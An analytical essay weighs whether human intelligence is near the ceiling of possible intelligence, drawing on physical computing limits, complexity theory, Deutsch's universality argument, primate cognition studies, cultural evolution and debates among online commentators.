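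The test is also a poor guide to the models' general ability. Any of them could copy a short string if asked, which would have scored higher than the newest models did, so their zeros probably reflect failed attempts at something harder. The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory and excluded those sequences from the main score, which may have excluded some real skill too. The interview in Nautilus begins with an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the main idea coming from the AI. Zenil says this is because such systems now combine a language model with symbolic tools. The researchers also warn that a system could excel at their test and still lack common sense.

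Compression has a strict limit that holds for every mind. There are 2^100 different sequences of 100 binary digits, but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits. So fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits, and even a superintelligence could not compress the others further. Unlike typical sequences, the data that people care about, such as those on planets, languages and proteins, are full of patterns, although chaotic systems such as the weather remain hard to predict for anyone with imperfect measurements. How far intelligence can rise above the human level therefore depends on how many patterns people have missed, which can't be determined by counting sequences.

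### The brain compared with physical limits

The human brain is far from the physical limits on computing on all the usual measures. If it were close to them, the near-ceiling claim would have strong support. Luke Muehlhauser lists several of these measures in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, and concludes that human intelligence is "not a natural plateau". The table combines his comparisons with other common ones.

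| Constraint | Human brain | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching rate of a basic part | About 100 times a second | Billions of times a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to 75 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, about 4 million times faster |
| Steps in sequence | About 100 in any rapid computation | Billions a second |
| Size | A skull that fits through the birth canal | A building or larger |
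| Power | About 20 watts | Several gigawatts for the largest planned sites |

Some neurons and nerve fibres are a few times faster than these figures, but this makes little difference when the gaps are millionfold or more.

Signal speed also limits how large a brain could usefully be. At 75 metres a second, a signal needs about two thousandths of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could, in principle, send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

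Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the switching rate of transistors to estimate how fast a machine could think. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then reproduce a million spikes a second, while a neuron fires 100 times a second. The machine would therefore think 10,000 times faster than a person.

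The weak point is the figure of 1,000, which covers how a neuron passes on a spike but leaves out the calculation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for that calculation, though they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in sequence. If it needed 100,000, the machine would still be about 100 times faster than a person. The argument gives a physical limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that someone knows how to build the right circuits.

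Energy wouldn't prevent such speeds either. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a brain, using the same energy per thought, would need 200 kilowatts. A gigawatt site could run 5,000 of them. Today's chips may use far more energy than a brain for the same work, but that is a limit of current hardware and could change.

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that an AI is easier to enlarge than a human brain. Adding processors isn't always trivial, but it is easier than expanding the human birth canal. MIRI therefore thinks AI is unlikely to remain for long at the level of the best human scientists. This is a good reason to doubt that the constraints on human brains will also constrain machines, but it supports expecting much greater intelligence only if adding processors keeps making a mind more intelligent.

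Brains may also be far from the limit in how well they learn. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that humans spend only a small fraction of their time on focused academic learning, often from poor material. A mind with the same hardware could therefore be better trained. Forethought adds that brain algorithms must work within biological constraints and that people must coordinate through language, which leaves further room for improvement. These arguments concern how well a mind uses its hardware, which is harder to quantify than speed or size because no one has observed a brain after thirty years of ideal training.

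### The energy cost of computing

Physics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that resetting a bit, so that a memory cell ends up at zero whatever it held before, must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, each erasure takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

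Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. Dividing the Landauer figure by the lower estimate suggests that physics would allow 7 million times as much computing for the same power. That ratio can't be taken literally, because the Landauer figure counts bit erasures, while the brain estimates count additions or multiplications of two numbers. An ordinary chip carries out each of these operations in many small logical steps, and each step may erase bits. If an operation takes 1,000 erasures, the ratio falls to 7,000.

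The brain estimates describe how powerful a computer would have to be to do a brain's work. Researchers infer this from numbers of neurons and synapses, or from the computing needed to match a small part of the brain. The estimates don't count physical events in the brain, and the brain may erase far more bits than that work requires.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so it isn't a strict limit on computing per watt. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid most erasures. But real machines also have to correct errors and finish in a reasonable time, both of which use energy. The brain probably falls short of the physical limit by a large factor, though nobody knows whether it is thousands or millions.

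Most of the physical room for computing beyond the brain comes from using more power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine could use a gigawatt, which is 50 million times as much. Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including the speed of light and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold. All of these limits are far beyond human scale. Anyone who believes that the limit of intelligence is close to humans therefore has to concede that physics permits vastly more computing than a brain performs, and argue that the extra computing would achieve little.

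### What extra computing buys

Even a large increase in computing power may only slightly increase the size of the problems a computer can solve. Suppose a committee has to choose which of 40 projects to fund, and a computer finds the best choice by checking every combination. Each additional project doubles the number of combinations. A computer a million times more powerful could handle only about 20 more projects in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

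Chess shows the same effect. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead d half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player) means examining about 35^d positions. A millionfold increase in computing therefore extends the search by only about four half-moves. Alpha-beta search reduces the work by skipping any line once it has found a reply that makes the line not worth playing. If it always examines the best moves first, it needs only about 35^(d/2) positions. Each further half-move then multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about 5.9, so a millionfold increase in computing extends the search by just under eight half-moves.

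Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective" computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it grows a millionfold in six years, which would let the committee consider 20 more projects. The next six years would add another 20. If intelligence worked like the committee's search, a mind could keep improving forever without becoming much more able in any period that people care about.

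The main reply is that intelligence is largely the ability to avoid such searches. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching better. A good chess program, for example, learns to judge a position without following every line to the end. On this view, more computing power does not automatically produce more intelligence, but a more intelligent mind can make better use of the computing power it has.

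Better methods can make much larger problems solvable. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 workers to 20 jobs, and a program that could only just try them all would reach only 24 workers with a million times more computing power. Mathematicians have found a method that takes roughly n³ steps for n workers, or about 8,000 steps for 20. With that method, a millionfold increase in computing power raises the number of workers from 20 to 2,000. Someone who knew only the first method might have concluded that large assignment problems were beyond any physical mind.

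For a large class of problems, including finding the shortest route through many cities, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this, though no one has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't avoid it either.

In practice the worst case often doesn't arise. In 2006 researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits. Genewein and colleagues also note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst-case limits imply.

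This supports the far-ceiling claim less than it seems to. If a problem has good shortcuts, machines of ordinary intelligence can use them too. Simple methods from the 1970s typically find delivery routes within a few percent of the shortest, so a perfect mind could typically reduce a company's driving by at most a few percent. A greater intelligence could far outperform humans only on problems where good methods exist that people haven't yet found. The assignment problem was once one of these, and nobody knows which problems still are.

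More computing power can also run more minds. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They think millions of fast copies of a human-level AI might meet this standard even if no copy was more intelligent than a person. They call a plateau near human level "unlikely", at least for AI collectives, because of the current theory of machine intelligence and the general advantages of digital minds, such as speed, memory, exact copying and shared experience.

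The claim that humans are near the ceiling is harder to defend against an argument about collectives than against one about individual minds, but adding copies also has limits. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, even an unlimited number of workers can finish it at most ten times faster than one worker could. Faster hardware can shorten those steps if they consist of thinking, but not if they are the slow experiments Kelly had in mind.

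## Whether a mind that can understand anything has reached the top

The best reason to think that humans are close to the ceiling comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate all the others. This universal machine reads another machine's table from its tape and follows those rules. Every computer built since can do only what the universal machine could do, given enough time and tape. A phone and a supercomputer can therefore run the same programs, and they differ only in speed and storage.

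If minds are like this, there may be a threshold with nothing above it except more speed and memory, and humans may already have crossed it. The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online post, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as people long have with pencil and paper. If we lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he argues, then the world is not explicable, a claim he considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

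DragonGod reaches a similar view by a different route, describing the human brain as a "universal learner" that can grasp any concept that any agent could grasp. Put together, the argument for a near ceiling has six steps:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with writing materials is a universal computer.
3. Human understanding is universal too, so people can come to understand anything that any mind could.
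4. Other minds can therefore exceed humans only in speed, memory and other quantities.
5. More of those quantities would make little difference to what a mind can achieve.
6. The ceiling is therefore only slightly above humans.

Deutsch argues for the first four steps. He replaces the fifth with the claim that people can add whatever speed and memory they lack. DragonGod accepts all six steps but has some doubt about the fifth.

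### Universal computers that are not intelligent

Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a patient person can carry out the same steps. A truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no human has, as one commenter on the post about Deutsch points out. But no laptop or superintelligence has it either, so lacking it doesn't put us below any other mind.

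A bigger problem is that even a very simple system can be a universal computer. In a system called Rule 110, a row of cells changes colour in steps, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this row can run any program if the starting pattern encodes it. That doesn't make the row nearly as intelligent as a mind can be, and the same goes for an ant's brain, which may also be universal in this sense.

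Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI as well. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his claim that human brains and AI foundation models are both "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. But some of those models are far more capable than others, so if they all belong to the same class as humans, being in that class doesn't put a mind near the top.

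DragonGod accepts the point about ants but answers that the difference is in the software, because people, unlike ants, can learn to carry out any program. Carrying out a program by hand, however, is extremely slow. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined someone taking about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764. At 30 seconds per operation, a person would need about 950 million years to reproduce one second of a brain's work, using the lower estimate of 10^15 operations. They could run this part of another mind's program correctly and still have no idea what that mind had been thinking about.

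### From computing to understanding

A commenter on the post about Deutsch similarly argues that a young child could learn every symbol operation in a calculation about semiconductors and still not know what any of it was for. Another commenter correctly replied that Deutsch never equates computing with understanding. Deutsch treats the ability to explain as a separate kind of universality, which, unlike Turing's, has not been proved. He allows that it could have several levels, but he knows of no plausible argument for separating them, so he tentatively assumes that people acquired them all in one jump.

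A universal learner is provably impossible in one strict sense. Suppose a mind tries to predict each digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and every digit is the opposite of its prediction. The mind is always wrong, but a second mind could get every digit right by imitating the first and reversing its answers. If a computer can imitate the first mind, a slightly longer program can generate the sequence. So no mind that a computer can imitate, including a superintelligence, can discover every rule that a computer can follow.

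The example is contrived, because building the sequence requires a complete copy of the mind, but it shows that finding a rule is different from following one. If someone told the first mind how the sequence was made, it could work out the digits. DragonGod's claim that people can learn to compute anything computable is plausible if it means they can follow any method once they have it. Other minds could still be far better at finding methods.

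A system can also be universal in one domain but not in a wider one. Ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write every whole number, but not one half. A defender can answer that people noticed the gap and invented fractions. DragonGod similarly claims that a universal language can, in principle, express anything that any other language can. A commenter replied that people can extend a language only to fit the thoughts they can have, and wouldn't notice if there were others.

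The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there are thoughts human minds cannot reach, a view known as cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead it to that theory. McGinn thought humans were closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We learn about consciousness only through introspection and about brain tissue only through observation, and he thought neither could lead us to what connects them. He also held that the connection is entirely natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it.

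Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't work against McGinn. A fact can have an explanation even if humans can't grasp it, just as quantum theory was true when the most intelligent animals on Earth were apes. Deutsch has a better reply in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He says anyone who claims something is impossible has to explain why. Mathematicians can prove some propositions undecidable, but calling it hubris to expect to understand everything isn't an argument. McGinn does offer an explanation, though it is disputed, since physicists arrived at electrons without perceiving them directly. Deutsch also tells Patel that no experiment could refute his own theory, so the lack of a proven limit is only weak support for it.

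One argument for Deutsch's side does use evidence. If minds were only bundles of special skills, we might expect some animals to succeed by methods we could never understand. An octopus, for example, might regularly get what it wanted in ways no biologist could explain. In practice, researchers can usually work out what an animal is doing and why it works. This suggests that human understanding is unusually broad, but the comparison is only with animals that don't do science, so it can't show how we would compare with a mind that was better at science than we are.

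Specialised brain parts are less of an obstacle than they may seem. Deutsch asks Patel to imagine someone born without the part of the brain needed for love or mathematical insight. That part receives and sends signals like any other, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. If so, people could in principle overcome McGinn's kind of closure by adding the missing part, but they would then be understanding the theory with better brains than anyone has now.

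Whether some things are beyond human understanding is a separate question from whether the limit of intelligence lies far above us. Even if humans could never understand consciousness, a mind that did but was otherwise like ours would be only slightly more intelligent than we are. Another mind might outperform us at almost everything even though we could eventually follow all of its thoughts.

### Where universality would begin

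If universality is all or nothing, some people may not have it. A commenter on DragonGod's post asked whether it begins at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. The commenter also asked why being ten points below that threshold would make someone permanently unable to understand quantum physics, when an extra ten points above it would only save time. If there is no such threshold, universality comes in degrees, and another mind could have more of it than the most intelligent human.

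Patel puts a similar question to Deutsch, citing a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answers that so many people can't all have defective hardware. He thinks their difficulty is in their software, which includes what they have learned and want to learn. He compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. In his view, only something like brain damage puts a person below the threshold. He even guesses that someone could transfer a human mind's program into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons.

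The comparison with Mandarin is fair for reading, which depends heavily on schooling. It is less convincing for inventing quantum algorithms, which very few people manage even with years of training and strong motivation. Patel also mentions identical twins who grew up apart but have similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggests that some unknown factor, such as how parents treat a child around age four, could explain the similarity. That is possible, but an unidentified factor could be used to defend almost any theory, and Deutsch himself objects to explanations that could be applied to anything.

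Deutsch could have answered more simply that nearly everyone may be universal, but that inherited differences in speed and memory make some people learn much faster than others. This would be consistent with universality, but it would undermine the claim that speed and memory make little difference, because they would help explain why one person struggles with a deposit slip and another founds a branch of physics. Defending both claims requires attributing nearly all of that gap to culture and motivation, as Deutsch does.

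A similar problem arises at the lower end. Patel describes a cat that jumps from a countertop at a door handle to open the door, which looks like forming a theory and testing it. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, humans may have a less limited form that still isn't complete. Deutsch replies that the cat is running a very sophisticated genetic program that evolved for things like jumping onto branches. He adds that a dog stuck in a bush will shake itself but never try a move that makes matters worse at first. These examples show how flexible instinct can be, but they don't settle whether creativity comes in degrees.

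Followers of Deutsch apply the same distinction to AI. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* claims that language models only remix what already exists, while people create explanations that past data did not contain. An amateur's use of ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem is hard to reconcile with that view if the main idea came from the AI. A defender could call the idea a recombination of known ones, but the same is true of many human discoveries. Without a test that separates invention from recombination, nobody can tell which machines have crossed the threshold.

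A mind could also cross a real threshold without a sudden jump in ability. One participant in a related online discussion agrees that universality is all or nothing but expects the skills behind it to grow gradually, both before and after a mind crosses the threshold. On that view, crossing it is no sign that a mind has reached the top.

### Understanding eventually and finding in time

Deutsch's notion of understanding leaves out much of what intelligence is for. He accepts that nobody could solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. He also says that if the laws of physics contained a function that no one could compute, we would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the function's properties. But general intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and reaching them often requires the route or the prediction itself.

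Understanding an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose someone multiplies two ten-digit primes and asks a person to recover them using pencil, paper and a list of primes. Turing's 30 seconds for adding two five-digit numbers is about six seconds a digit. At that rate, checking a proposed answer by multiplying the two primes takes about 20 minutes, for about 200 single-digit steps. The obvious way to find the answer is to divide the big number by each prime in turn, a search that a laptop can finish in seconds. By hand, each division takes about 20 minutes, and there are about 51 million primes with fewer than ten digits, so the person would work for more than 1,900 years without sleep before reaching the first ten-digit prime.

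The person in this example understands the problem completely. They know what a prime is, why the method works and how to check the answer. They lack only speed and accuracy. The person in Turing's example answered 105621, which is wrong by 100. A similar mistake in the one division that mattered would make the searcher miss the answer.

A better idea helps too. In 1975 the mathematician John Pollard published a method that typically finds a factor of this size in tens of thousands of steps instead of tens of millions. The steps are longer, so doing it by hand would still take roughly a lifetime. Someone who is good at school algebra can learn the method in an afternoon, but people had studied primes for more than two thousand years before Pollard found it. This is partly because nobody had much use for it before computers, but an idea can still be much harder to find than to understand.

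Deutsch replies that the person should use the laptop. He quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and tells Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that people can expand their memory and speed so easily. The laptop helps here because someone can write the program. If a problem needs an idea that nobody has had, people can't write a program that produces it on demand unless they can build a machine that thinks well. They would then have to connect that machine to their brains closely enough to share its thoughts.

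If Deutsch is right about this, humans can keep up with other minds, but that doesn't support the view that the limit of intelligence is close to the present human level. If people can make themselves think a million times faster by adding hardware, then minds far more intelligent than anyone alive today are physically possible.

Goldfeder and colleagues go too far in the other direction. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly universal, limited time, memory and attention confine people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". But this is true of every physical mind. A typical rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes about 10^30 bits to write down, far more than all the world's computers can store. The important question is whether another mind could handle many more of the problems that people care about. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's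 co-authors, makes a better argument in his remarks on chess, which The Decoder also reports. He says people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough lines of play. Any chess player can understand a winning move after a computer has shown why it works, but that understanding comes too late to help them win the game.

One commenter on DragonGod's post took a position between the two claims. They agreed that general intelligence is all or nothing and that no higher kind of thinking exists, but thought DragonGod underestimated the effect of larger memory, faster thought and freedom from bias. They added that most people use their general intelligence only some of the time and otherwise rely on habit. They thought that comparing humans with ants was still a fairly good guide to how much more effective a superintelligence could be.

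Another commenter gave the example of cutting a mind's error rate from 5 percent to 0.000001 percent. If any wrong step makes a plan fail, a 100-step plan succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time at the higher rate, while a million-step plan succeeds 99 percent of the time at the lower one. Both minds are capable of the same kinds of thought, but only the more accurate one can use long plans. Human organisations reduce errors by checking each other's work, so the real gap would be smaller than in this example, though checking also takes time.

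DragonGod conceded that an AI that could pursue many lines of thought at once might have a huge advantage, and might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human researchers centuries. DragonGod still considered this a smaller gap than the one between chimpanzees and humans, because humans would eventually solve the problems and chimpanzees never would. That difference is real and would matter to someone with unlimited time. But if one mind needs a thousand years for a proof and another needs a day, the slower one can't compete for any goal with a deadline. In the thousand years that forty generations of mathematicians might spend on the proof, the faster mind could complete 365,000 of similar difficulty.

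Another of DragonGod's defences is that extra speed and memory may help little, because many useful kinds of thinking involve searches that grow exponentially. This repeats the argument about the committee and its 40 projects, and it doesn't depend on universality. Exponential search would limit machines just as much if human understanding had gaps, and it wouldn't limit them if people had overlooked enough good shortcuts, even if human understanding had no gaps.

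## What evolution and the differences between people show

The brains of human ancestors had been growing for about two million years when people built the first cities, less than ten thousand years ago. If creatures with slightly weaker minds could have built cities, they would probably have done so earlier. This suggests that humans are close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs. The AI researcher John Wentworth, in a comment on *How Smart Are Humans?*, repeats a saying that "humans are as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world". If so, there is no particular reason to expect humans to be close to the maximum.

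The same reasoning applies to early aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' best flight on their first successful day lasted only 59 seconds, because they had been improving their designs step by step and flew as soon as one was barely good enough. That machine was a poor guide to how fast or how far an aeroplane could fly.

People may have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for farming by the time they began it. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and hominins with very large brains lived more than half a million years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Peoples who had lived apart for tens of thousands of years then took it up independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, within several thousand years of each other. The same mutations are unlikely to have spread through all of them at about that time. The warmer, steadier climate after the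 last ice age explains the timing better, which implies that people were intelligent enough to farm long before they did.

A bigger limitation is that the argument can't show that the ceiling is far away, because it would work equally well if the ceiling were low. If the best possible mind were only slightly better than the minimum for civilisation, the first civilised species would still have started near that minimum, and its history would look just like ours. But the argument does explain why humans are at their present level without mentioning the ceiling, which removes one reason for thinking that the most intelligent animal on Earth must be near the ceiling.

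### Whether language was a step that cannot be repeated

In *How Smart Are Humans?*, Joar Skalse hypothesises that most of the visible gap between humans and other primates comes from language. Humans have gone to space and orangutans haven't, but humans without language couldn't have gone either. Skalse would not be surprised if orangutans that acquired language, and improved in no other way, eventually outcompeted humans who lacked it. If he is right, the achievements of civilisation make the gap between ape and human minds look much larger than it is, and people can't use that apparent gap to predict how far intelligence could rise above the human level.

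Skalse's evidence about humans without language is weak. He mentions children who grew up among animals and apparently solved problems no better than animals do. A commenter replies that the few well-documented cases may involve children with developmental disabilities. Skalse also cites Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language, but he concedes that severe abuse could explain her difficulties. Another commenter compares such a child to a supercomputer running a simple video game. Humans can learn physics if someone teaches them, but teaching has never enabled a chimpanzee to do so.

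Language is also hard to separate from the rest of intelligence. One commenter asks whether a monkey with perfect communication, but no other improvement, could learn calculus. If it couldn't, then something besides language separates us from monkeys. Skalse answers that animals can't study mathematics or be motivated to try, so nobody knows how well they would do if they could. That is a fair reason for uncertainty, but the ability to direct one's thinking at an unfamiliar problem for years is surely part of general intelligence.

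Wentworth's main answer accepts the hypothesis but draws the opposite conclusion. If humans owe their advantage to passing on knowledge, he argues, AI should have a much larger one, because human language is a primitive way of doing it. By the same reasoning as before, the first species to take over the world with language probably had a version that was barely good enough. Attempts to train a student to match an unusually accomplished person usually fail, whereas an accomplished AI can be copied exactly. Wentworth thinks AI systems may also be able to merge two minds, which would combine their knowledge far better than conversation does.

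A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* agrees that AI could pass on knowledge much better than people, but is unsure how much this would add compared with being able to do it at all. Skalse accepts that unchecked AI systems would probably end up with most of the power on Earth. He distinguishes this from individual AIs being overwhelmingly intelligent, because people might control such systems by limiting their memory, data or contact with one another. Wentworth thinks a group with these advantages would be far more intelligent than any group of humans, even if no member was. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether to count the group as one mind.

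### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Skalse's hypothesis predicts that young children who haven't yet learned much from other people should reason about as well as apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested something close to this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days.

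Half of the test battery consisted of tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as an experimenter moved cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using tools. The other half consisted of social tasks, such as copying a solution, following a pointing finger, and working out what someone was trying to do. The table shows the share of correct responses.

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
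| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical tasks, overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social tasks, overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' views and aims | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues think humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later give children access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. They concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence than apes, because the children should then have been ahead by about as much on both halves of the tests.

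The tie on physical tasks is less solid than the averages suggest. The tool-use task was a single trial in which participants had to reach a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. On the other three tasks about cause and effect, children averaged 80 percent and chimpanzees 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and suggest that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would be much closer to a difference in general intelligence.

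The social gap is disputed too. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that this study and others like it compared groups that differed in more than species. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, while most of the apes had not. The groups also differed in age, in how researchers recruited them, and in the setting and procedure of the tests. In an earlier study of pointing, the average ape did worse than the children, but two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. A result that depends so heavily on upbringing is poor evidence of inborn differences between the species.

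Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose brains are much smaller than apes'. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall, and chimpanzees beat macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either these animals are much closer in intelligence than most people think, or the tasks don't detect the differences. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the battery may underestimate differences between species because its designers were looking for specifically human skills.

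Even if every score is accurate, two-and-a-half-year-olds are a poor stand-in for adult humans. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly grown, while a toddler's brain has many years of development ahead. The study supports the idea that learning from others gives humans an early lead, but it can't show that an adult physicist and an adult chimpanzee reason about equally well and differ only in what others taught them.

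### Knowledge that builds up

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe much of their intelligence to culture. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that inventions come mainly from many people learning from one another and recombining what they learn, rather than from a talented few. In this sense, a society works as a "collective brain". They name three main influences on the rate of innovation: how connected people are, how accurately they pass on ideas and practices, and how much those ideas and practices vary.

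A simple example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy could matter. Suppose each generation invents k new skills and passes on a fraction f of those it already has. The number of skills grows until losses cancel out inventions, and settles at

N = k / (1 − f).

If each generation invents one skill and passes on half of its skills, the group ends up with 2 skills. If it passes on 90 percent, the group ends up with 10, and at 99 percent it ends up with 100. A modest improvement in learning from others could produce a large difference in what a species knows, even if no individual became more inventive. This supports Skalse's warning against judging a species' brains by its technology, such as spacecraft.

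The formula also supports Wentworth's reply, because going from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies the total by ten again. But modern societies already keep most of their discoveries in books and databases. Their problem is that each person starts from nothing and can learn only a little of that knowledge in one lifetime. A copied AI would avoid that problem. How much of an advantage this gives it depends on how many of the remaining discoveries require knowing several fields at once, which nobody can estimate well.

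Culture also raises the standard a superintelligence would have to beat. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes how political, legal and scientific institutions can lead crowds to act wisely instead of mindlessly. A mind that could outthink any lone human might still do worse than a research institute. But if much of what looks like individual genius comes from culture, no one has yet seen what a large improvement in individual minds would do.

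### Whether evolution still rewards intelligence

A different argument for a limit near the human level is based on natural selection. Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, argues that selection stops raising intelligence at two points. The first comes before language, when groups become unstable if their members get too intelligent, because more intelligent primates are better at cheating one another. Language and complex brains let humans get past this limit and live in enormous groups. The second comes once shared ideas hold those groups together, as they do now, and Miles infers that selection then no longer raises intelligence. He concludes that no intelligent species anywhere will evolve far beyond us, and that aliens will have an average IQ of about 100.

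This would be a limit on what evolution produces rather than on what is possible. Miles says that humans are the most intelligent beings the universe can get to "naturally", which leaves room for engineered minds. His argument also helps the case for a limit far above humans. If evolution stops improving minds as soon as they can sustain a culture, humans will stay near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, whatever the maximum may be.

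The claim that selection stops is doubtful. Natural selection continues as long as people with some genes leave more surviving descendants than people with others, and culture often changes which genes have this advantage. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult became common only after people began keeping dairy animals. Selection for intelligence may have weakened or even reversed, but a stable plateau requires selection to keep removing harmful mutations. Otherwise they would build up and intelligence would slowly fall.

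Evolution has also had little time to adapt brains to science. Writing has existed for about 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, and very few people in most of those generations did anything like research. In the discussion of Skalse's post, one commenter calls even the best humans "abysmal" at research. The commenter's example is the rectified linear unit, a function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The commenter says that a paper in *Nature* explained one of its benefits in 2000, the field ignored it for about a decade, and almost everyone was using it by 2015.

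Skalse asks what the commenter is comparing humans with, since any mind with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, and even an ideal researcher would miss things that look obvious later. This is true, but finding the idea in this example didn't require a hard search. It was already in a famous journal, and a researcher who could read and remember every relevant paper would probably have tried it years earlier. It is less clear how much such a researcher would gain overall, because a neglected paper is easy to pick out once we know it was right.

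### The village idiot and Einstein

Comparing people with one another avoids some of the problems of comparing species, because people can take the same tests and share a language. Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence because their brains are so similar. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that if this is right, a machine that took a decade to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might reach the level of an average person one day and Einstein's the next.

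AI Impacts collected evidence that the human range is wider than this. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Machines also took a long time to cross the human range in games. Chess programs took about forty years to go from a rating of 1300, a weak club player, to the world champion's 2800. Checkers programs took about as long to go from respectable amateur to world class.

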